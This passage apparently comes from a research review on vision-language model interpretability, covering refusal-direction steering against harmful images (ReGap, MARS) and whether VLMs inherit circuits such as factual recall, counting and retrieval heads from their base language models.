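Subtracting g at a layer can't directly add refusal at that layer, but activations in later layers moved towards refusal, and much more for harmful inputs than for harmless ones. The later layers must have been responding to something in the inputs to produce this difference. The refusal direction varies between layers, so g could have a small component along a later layer's version of it, but that component would move every input by the same amount.

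Their full method, ReGap, uses this response to set how strongly it corrects each input. The table compares ReGap with adding the text-derived refusal direction to every input. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of harmful image requests that the model understood but did not refuse. The second is accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with pictures.

| Model | No correction | Refusal direction added | ReGap |
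|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 82.1 / 25.0 | 3.5 / 9.2 | 17.1 / 25.4 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 86.4 / 43.4 | 6.5 / 16.2 | 30.6 / 45.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 83.8 / 50.0 | 49.8 / 25.6 | 48.5 / 50.6 |

The refusal direction still controls refusal in these models, as adding it shows, but adding it to every input ruins ordinary performance. ReGap avoids this damage but doesn't work everywhere. On a different safety benchmark, it lowered MiniCPM-o's failure rate only from 69.8% to 65.4%.

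### MARS: refusal directions from text, applied to images

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) also steer along a text-derived direction, but only for inputs that appear unsafe. Their method, MARS (*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*), needs no harmful images. It takes the direction from the VLM's own backbone running on text, not from the separate base language model. The results therefore bear on whether images can trigger refusal, but they don't test whether the base model's direction still works after vision-language training.

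For each VLM, D'Incà and colleagues run 100 harmful and 100 harmless text instructions and keep the harmful ones that the model refuses and the harmless ones that it answers. The difference between the two average activations, scaled to length 1, is the direction d. They also average the activations for 128 randomly coloured images, which gives a vector μ for the effect of having an image at all. A new input's activation h counts as potentially unsafe if

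(h − μ)·d > 0

If so, MARS adds a multiple of d to h. The length of this step is the distance from h − μ to the nearer of the two text averages, which D'Incà and colleagues centre in the same way. They choose the layer using text prompts and the coloured images.

Five recent VLMs were asked to caption about 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe pictures. The table gives their refusal rates and their accuracy on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions, before and after steering.

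| VLM | Unsafe pictures refused | Safe pictures refused | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 → 43.3 | 0.1 → 1.3 | 39.8 → 39.8 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 → 68.1 | 0.1 → 7.3 | 50.1 → 50.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2 → 70.4 | 0.5 → 10.3 | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 → 78.5 | 0.1 → 2.2 | 50.8 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 → 51.1 | 0.1 → 0.6 | 50.8 → 38.2 |

Steering produces large gains in all five models, but some of the side effects are also large. InternVL3.5 refused to caption one safe picture in ten. Qwen3.5 refused almost none but lost 12.6 points on MMMU, so steering can hurt performance on other tasks even when it causes few refusals on captioning.

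MARS has to subtract μ, because without that step it made Molmo2 refuse 99.2% of safe pictures and InternVL3.5 refuse 63.9%. D'Incà and colleagues found that raw image activations point towards refusal whether or not the picture is safe. This seems to contradict Zou and colleagues' finding that images push activations towards "safe".

However, the two measurements have different reference points. Suppose answered text requests average 10 along the refusal direction and refused ones average 14. An image input at 11 has a large positive value, but it is much closer to the answered requests. If its captioned version was at 13, the picture moved the input away from refusal. The models' behaviour is consistent with this interpretation, since without steering they refused at most 0.5% of the safe pictures. The studies also mostly used different VLMs, so some of the disagreement may be real.

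D'Incà and colleagues don't compare their text directions with directions computed from harmful images. Their closest comparison is with SASA, a safety classifier trained on multimodal data, which replaces answers it judges unsafe with a fixed refusal. SASA caught 90.0% of unsafe pictures in Gemma 3 but also refused 71.1% of safe ones. In Qwen3-VL, it caught only 20.1% of unsafe pictures, far fewer than MARS. The comparison is useful for choosing a safeguard, but it can't show whether a text direction is as good as an image direction, because SASA works differently.

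### A lost direction or an untriggered one

For frozen backbones, the evidence clearly favours the view that the refusal direction is intact but images fail to trigger it. MiniGPT-4 is a likely example, since it is described as training only a projection layer, with Vicuna frozen. It showed the same shift and almost the same failure rates as LLaVA-1.5, whose backbone did change. The problem therefore probably does not require changed weights.

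In VLMs with trained backbones, most of the lost safety is also better explained by a failure to trigger refusal. LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen-VL-Chat kept nearly all of their base models' refusals on text, and correcting the image shift restored many refusals in LLaVA-1.5. Xu and colleagues also trained a new VLM from Mistral, updating the whole language model in the second stage. They added a loss that pulled image activations towards those of matching captions. Without any safety training on images, this model avoided toxic responses to 21% of their pictures on average, compared with 0.9% for LLaVA-NeXT.

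Vision-language training may still have weakened refusal itself. LLaVA-1.5-13B refused only 33 of the 100 harmful text instructions when D'Incà and colleagues tested it. They didn't test its base model, Vicuna, which may have refused almost as few. Even with so few refusals to work from, MARS raised LLaVA-1.5's refusals of unsafe pictures by 28.1 points.

The MARS tests don't include a VLM known to have a frozen backbone. InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-1.5 have trained backbones, and Qwen3.5 has no text-only base model. D'Incà and colleagues don't say how the developers trained the others.

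None of these studies tests whether the base language model's refusal vector still works in a backbone whose weights changed during VLM training. The VLM could refuse exactly as before even if its refusal direction had rotated. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measures the cosine similarity between refusal directions before and after post-training in text-only Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models, but no one appears to have published the same comparison between a language model and its VLM. The test described earlier for persona vectors, with Vicuna and LLaVA-1.5, would work equally well for refusal.

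## Whether the same circuits do the work

A VLM could give the same answer as its base language model, and even respond to the same steering vectors, while using different attention heads and MLPs. Circuit studies examine those components directly, but they often don't test whether the VLM inherited its circuits from the base model. Suppose Qwen2 counts the trees in a written list with a particular circuit. To learn whether Qwen2-VL kept that circuit, a researcher would check whether it also uses it to count written lists. Most studies instead do the equivalent of comparing how Qwen2-VL counts trees in a photograph with how it counts them in a list. That comparison involves only the VLM, so it can't show what the VLM kept from Qwen2.

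### Text and image versions of one task

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) created five tasks, each with a text version and an image version. In the counting task, the model receives either a list of seven objects or a picture of objects, followed by a question such as "How many are trees?" The other tasks cover arithmetic, the colours of objects in a row, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene.

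The models tested were Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. Qwen2-VL was built on the text-only model Qwen2, and Pixtral on the text-only Mistral NeMo. Gemma 3 was trained on images from the start, so it has no text-only base model.

To find each circuit, they paired every prompt p with a prompt p′ that has a different answer. They then scored each component u, which could be an attention head or a single MLP neuron at one token position:

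E(u) = |(a_u(p′) − a_u(p)) · g_u|

Here a_u is the component's activation, and g_u is the gradient of the difference in output score between the two answers, averaged over five steps between the two inputs. This is a form of attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate activation patching.

They kept the highest-scoring components and replaced every other activation with its value from p′. To measure how much of the model's behaviour survived, they computed the circuit's faithfulness:

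F = (D_circuit − D_none) / (D_full − D_none)

D is the difference in output score between the right answer and the other one. D_full comes from the intact model, and D_none from a run with every component replaced. Each circuit was the smallest with a faithfulness above 80%. On average, the circuits contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for images, which take up more tokens.

Nikankin and colleagues compared the circuits at three kinds of position: the list or picture, the question, and the final token before the answer. They measured overlap as the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either circuit, rescaled so that random circuits score 0% and identical ones score 100%. They also swapped components between the two circuits at each kind of position.

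| Position | Overlap between text and image circuits | Faithfulness after swapping |
|---|---|---|
| List or picture | Almost 0 | As low as with random components |
| Question | 12% | Little change |
| Final token | 38% | Little change |

The two circuits share very few components at question positions, yet either set works in place of the other. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that different components perform equivalent functions there. Some of the mismatch may come from the method used to find the circuits. If several heads have similar effects, small differences in score decide which ones the circuit includes, so even two searches on different samples of the same text prompts would not fully agree. The swaps are better evidence than overlap of what the components do, and they show a real difference only in how the model processes the list or picture.

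Image tokens become more similar to text in later layers, so Nikankin and colleagues tried giving earlier layers a more text-like input. They saved the image tokens' activations from a later layer and inserted them at an earlier layer in a second run, a method called back-patching. This raised accuracy on the image tasks by an average of 4.6 points and closed about 32% of the gap with text. Pixtral gained 17.8 points on judging moods, but no model gained more than 2.4 points on factual recall.

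These gains are probably inflated because the layers were chosen as the best from a large search. The same procedure on text prompts gave smaller gains in about 79% of cases, but text accuracy was often already close to 100%, so it had less room to rise.

None of these experiments tested the base models, Qwen2 and Mistral NeMo, so they don't show where the VLMs' text circuits came from. Gemma 3 also had largely separate circuits for text and images, so the separation can arise without adding images to a finished language model.

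### Recalling a fact about something in a picture

Factual recall is a clearer case of a text mechanism that a VLM may fail to use. When a text model processes "Perito Moreno Glacier", MLPs in its early layers add facts about the glacier to the residual stream at the name's tokens. Attention heads in later layers then carry the relevant fact to the final token. A VLM given a photograph must first recognise the glacier. If it does so only in the middle layers, the early MLPs that store the facts have already run.

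In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on 14 VLMs. They asked each VLM to name the main subject of a picture from Wikipedia and discarded the example if the VLM failed. They then asked it a factual question about the subject, and asked a text model the same question with the subject's name included. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 questions for the nine VLMs with a text-only base model, first with direct answers and then with a prompt to reason before answering.

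| VLM | Text model | Direct: text model | Direct: VLM | Reasoning: text model | Reasoning: VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 41 | 24 | 45 | 30 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama-2-13B-chat | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral-Large | Mistral Large 2 | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
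| Pixtral-12B | Mistral NeMo | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 49 | 53 | 52 | 56 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36 | 31 | 42 | 40 |

The LLaVA models did worst, losing 11 to 18 points on direct answers when a picture replaced the name. The five models trained on images from the start, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3, lost at most 4. Architecture alone doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen2.5-VL, like the LLaVA models, feeds projected image tokens to a pretrained language model, yet it lost little or nothing. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that its multimodal training, on more than 4 trillion tokens, gave it time to learn to recognise things earlier.

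Liu and colleagues built LLaVA-1.5 from Vicuna, not from the text models listed for it, so different chat tuning may account for part of its loss. LLaVA-MORE is compared with the text model it was built from and shows the largest drop, so the main result doesn't depend on this mismatch.

Venhoff and colleagues then looked for the layers that mattered to the models' answers, using 100 correctly answered questions per model. They added noise to the subject's name or to the image tokens and estimated the effect of restoring each layer's attention and MLP outputs. In the text models, the early layers mattered at the name's tokens and the middle-to-late layers mattered at the final token. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B showed the same pattern with pictures. In the three LLaVA models they examined, only the later layers at the final token mattered.

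To test whether the early MLPs were the missing step, one experiment saved the text model's MLP outputs at the name's tokens and inserted them into the LLaVA model. The LLaVA model's input contains no name, so the insertion position was chosen using gradients. The experiment used questions that the text model had answered correctly and the LLaVA model had not. On average, inserting the MLP outputs recovered 35% of the lost accuracy, compared with 16% at random positions and 13% with back-patching.

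The 35% figure overstates how well this works, because the search for a position favours whatever pushes the VLM towards the text model's answer, which is always correct on these questions. The inserted outputs may also already contain the answer. If Llama's MLPs have added "Argentina" to the glacier's representation, LLaVA only needs to read it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether LLaVA's own early MLPs could still recall the fact if they received a clear representation of the glacier. But it suggests that LLaVA's later layers can still use vectors from a text model, which would be unlikely if multimodal training had thoroughly rearranged the residual stream.

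The timing evidence comes from linear classifiers trained to tell which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed. Their accuracy stayed low in the early layers of the LLaVA models and rose sharply in the middle-to-late layers, but it was high throughout Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3. The classifiers used only the question's tokens, so LLaVA might identify the object earlier at the image tokens and transfer that information to the question's tokens in later layers.

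*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this possibility in PaliGemma-3B. Image tokens with related content were already close together when they entered the language model, but attention to them stayed low until the last few layers. Replacing their activations in layers 15–17 with those from layers 2–4 barely changed the output. Shanbhag and colleagues take this as proof that the image representations hardly change. However, the replacement would also have little effect if the model had already extracted most of the information it needed from the image tokens by layer 15.

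### Where image processing resembles text recall

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues found that how LLaVA-1.5 names objects partly resembles how text models recall facts. They showed that information about an object sits mainly in the image tokens that cover it. When they replaced those tokens and their neighbours, about 33 of 576, with an average image token, the object disappeared from 72% of the descriptions that had mentioned it, compared with 2% when they replaced 40 random tokens.

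They then blocked attention from these tokens to the final token. Blocking it in layers 1–10 did not affect accuracy, but blocking it in layers 15–24 reduced accuracy to 82% of its original level. A text model also moves information from the subject's name to the final token in its later layers.

This is compatible with the results on factual recall, because both studies found an important step at the final token in LLaVA's later layers. Naming an object doesn't require the model to look up a stored fact, so there was no reason to expect the early MLPs to be involved in these experiments. Neo and colleagues compared LLaVA with published accounts of text models and did not run Vicuna, so the resemblance doesn't show that LLaVA inherited particular heads.

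LLaVA kept 67% of its accuracy even when attention from the object's tokens was blocked in every layer. Some information must therefore take another route, perhaps through the question. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the route depends on the task. In Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, information about relations between objects passed through the question's tokens before reaching the final token, while information for recognising an object went directly to the final token.

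An earlier study by Basu and colleagues is harder to reconcile with late recognition. According to Neo and colleagues, it found that LLaVA retrieved information from layers 1–4 when answering questions about pictures, compared with layers 4–7 in a text model. Venhoff and colleagues found no important early layers in LLaVA. The studies used different questions, which may explain the conflict, but nobody seems to have tested both sets of questions with the same method.

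### Circuit tracing and counting circuits

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) also maps circuits for visual tasks, in more detail, by using transcoders on Gemma-3-4B-it. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from that MLP's input. Replacing each MLP with a transcoder breaks the model's computation into features, and the researchers can then calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones on a given prompt. They group the features by meaning and draw the circuit, both by hand.

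In circuits for visual mathematics and for linking Mars with a space shuttle, only the higher layers had features that combined visual and semantic content. Features for visually similar things also tended to activate together, which Yang and colleagues interpret as a sign of a distinct visual space inside the language model.

Since Gemma 3 has no text-only parent, these circuits can't be evidence of inheritance. The method could be applied to a VLM that does have one, but researchers who trained separate transcoders on the two models would have to match features across them before comparing circuits.

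In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) mainly studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has a text-only base model. They made pairs of pictures that differed only in the number of black dots and patched activations from one picture's run into the other's. Up to about layer 15, patching the image tokens often changed the model's count. After that, the image tokens' influence fell and the final token's influence rose, peaking at layer 23.

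Patching individual heads identified 43 of 784 as important, which Che and colleagues sort into four types. Some early heads pick out colour and shape, middle-layer heads turn visual information into number concepts, and late heads gather the count. Two other late heads respond to whether an object is present and how hard it is to count.

The late heads that gather the count attend mostly to the text of the prompt, so they are the most likely to have had a similar role in Qwen2.5-7B. Che and colleagues aimed to explain counting in VLMs and don't compare these heads with those in Qwen2.5-7B. A researcher could test this by running Qwen2.5-7B on the written lists from Nikankin and colleagues' counting task and checking whether the same heads matter.

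### Retrieval heads before and after multimodal training

The closest published comparison of components on text prompts is of retrieval heads, a small set of attention heads that find relevant information in a long input. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-VL-8B on 128 text-only questions in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*. They scored each head by the attention from the question's tokens to the passage containing the answer, minus the attention when "N/A" replaced the question. Of the 58 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-VL, 46 were also among the top 58 in Qwen3. Two random sets of 58 from the model's 1,152 heads would share about three.

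In *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 18 models, some of which also accept audio. On two text retrieval tasks, they correlated the scores of all heads in each adapted model with those in the model it came from. The correlations were strong in every case and at least 0.97 for the SALMONN models, which add audio to existing VLMs.

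These results make it likely that retrieval heads keep their role on text-only prompts. But attention scores show which tokens a head attends to, not what it writes to the residual stream, so multimodal training could change a head's output without changing its attention pattern. Li and colleagues showed that the heads matter in Qwen3-VL. Switching off the retrieval heads found across four tasks reduced the model's score on a long-document test from 48.2% to 5.7%, while switching off random heads reduced it to 32.2%. They report no matching test in Qwen3 and note that a full circuit would also have to include MLPs and other heads.

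Text and images also share more of their retrieval heads than of the circuits Nikankin and colleagues found. Across six VLMs, the top heads for retrieving text and the top heads for retrieving pictures overlapped by 51% on average. When Li and colleagues rendered the text as an image, the heads that retrieved it overlapped with the original text heads by 79%. Which heads a VLM uses seems to depend more on the content being retrieved than on whether it arrives as text or image tokens.

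Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, looked for heads that find the part of a picture a phrase refers to. Switching off 20 of them reduced accuracy by up to 80 points, far more than switching off the same number of text retrieval heads. The heads found in one VLM were also critical in other VLMs built on the same language model, even with different image encoders, projectors and instruction tuning. This suggests that the base language model already determines which heads will be used for the visual task. Those heads may have had a related function in text that made them suitable for the visual task, which a researcher could check by examining them in the base model.

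### How circuits change when a text model is fine-tuned

Studies of text fine-tuning have compared whole circuits between a base model and its fine-tuned versions. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash and colleagues studied entity tracking, where a model must remember details such as which box contains which object. The base model's circuit was still present in three fine-tuned models and worked the same way, with some additional components. To find out why the fine-tuned models performed better, Prakash and colleagues patched activations from one model into another, a method they call cross-model activation patching.

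Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, found larger changes. They fine-tuned text models on mathematical tasks that the models initially did badly, and compared circuits at successive checkpoints. Relative to the size of the original circuit, the edges (connections between components) changed two to three times as much as the nodes (the components themselves). Most of the changed edges were in the middle layers, while the earliest layers changed little.

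Edges will usually change more than nodes with this measurement, because a node stays in the circuit as long as one of its important edges does. An edge whose score is close to the cut-off can also drop out and return between checkpoints, and each switch is counted as a change. Even so, the result shows that the same heads can remain in a circuit while the connections between them change. The retrieval-head comparisons can't detect this because they only check which heads are shared.

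Wang and colleagues think the two studies' results differ because Prakash and colleagues chose a task that the base model could already do. If the same holds for multimodal training, circuits for familiar text tasks should mostly persist, while tasks involving images should need more new connections. But neither study included images, and multimodal training may change a model differently.

### A direct test with one text task

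No published study appears to have found a complete circuit in a language model, found the circuit for the same text prompts in the VLM built from it, and patched activations between the two. Existing methods are enough to do this. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and LLaVA-MORE would be a suitable pair, with Nikankin and colleagues' written questions about landmarks as the task.

Both models would receive the same tokens, including the chat template, and no image. One prompt might ask which country the Eiffel Tower is in, and its pair would ask the same about the Colosseum. The researcher would keep only the pairs that both models answer correctly, so that a difference in circuits doesn't simply reflect a difference in ability.

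The researcher would then score every edge in each model and keep the same share of the highest-scoring edges, checking that both circuits are faithful. If E_L is the set of edges in Llama's circuit and E_V the set in LLaVA-MORE's, their overlap is

J = |E_L ∩ E_V| / |E_L ∪ E_V|

Suppose each circuit contains a share p of all edges. Two random circuits would have p² of the edges in common and 2p − p² in at least one of them, so the overlap expected by chance is

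J_chance = p / (2 − p)

For circuits with 5% of the edges, this is about 2.6%. That baseline is too easy to beat, because many tasks share edges for general functions such as producing a one-word answer. Llama's circuit for an unrelated task, such as arithmetic, would give a stricter baseline.

The overlap also needs a realistic maximum. The researcher could split the prompts in half, find a circuit in Llama from each half, and call their overlap J_max. The adjusted score is then

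J_adj = (J − J_chance) / (J_max − J_chance)

If J were 0.55 and J_max were 0.70, for example, J_adj would be about 0.78. The unadjusted 0.55 would make the circuits look much less alike than they are, because even two searches in the same model would reach only 0.70.

Nikankin and colleagues' swaps showed that components can do equivalent jobs without overlapping. The researcher should therefore also run LLaVA-MORE with only the edges from Llama's circuit and measure faithfulness. If it is nearly as high as with LLaVA-MORE's own circuit, Llama's circuit is still enough for the task, even if the search ranked other edges higher.

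Patching would test whether the shared components still write the same information in the same coordinates. While LLaVA-MORE processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, the researcher would replace one head's output with its output from the Colosseum prompt, once from LLaVA-MORE's own run and once from Llama's. Let D be LLaVA-MORE's output score for "Italy" minus its score for "France". The transfer ratio is

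T = ΔD_Llama / ΔD_own

where each ΔD is the change in D caused by the patch from that model. A patch from Llama also brings in general differences between the models that have nothing to do with landmarks. To correct for this, the researcher would insert Llama's output from the Eiffel Tower prompt as well and subtract its effect from ΔD_Llama. Only heads with a clear effect in LLaVA-MORE's own patch should count, because dividing by a ΔD_own near zero would make T meaningless.

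If the overlap and T are both high, LLaVA-MORE has kept the circuit and the coordinates it uses. A high overlap with a low T would suggest that the same heads perform the task but write their results in different directions, as in a model with a rotated residual stream. If the overlap is low and Llama's edges are no longer enough for the task, multimodal training has probably changed the mechanism.

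Luo and colleagues showed that whole task vectors transfer from Vicuna to LLaVA-1.5, which makes a high T plausible. But they patched the full residual stream at one token, so their result can't show which heads or MLPs kept their roles.

A VLM with a frozen backbone would help check the method. On text-only prompts, it should have the same circuit as its parent and a T of 1, so any other result would indicate an error in the code or a difference in the prompts. LLaVA-1.5 after its first training stage could be compared with Vicuna for this check.

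The researcher could then place an unrelated picture before the same text, to see whether image tokens disrupt a circuit that still works on text alone. Replacing the landmark's name with its photograph would come last, because this removes the name's tokens and leaves no obvious place to insert activations from Llama. The amount of compute should be manageable, since all of Nikankin and colleagues' experiments, on five tasks in three VLMs, took roughly 200 to 300 GPU hours.
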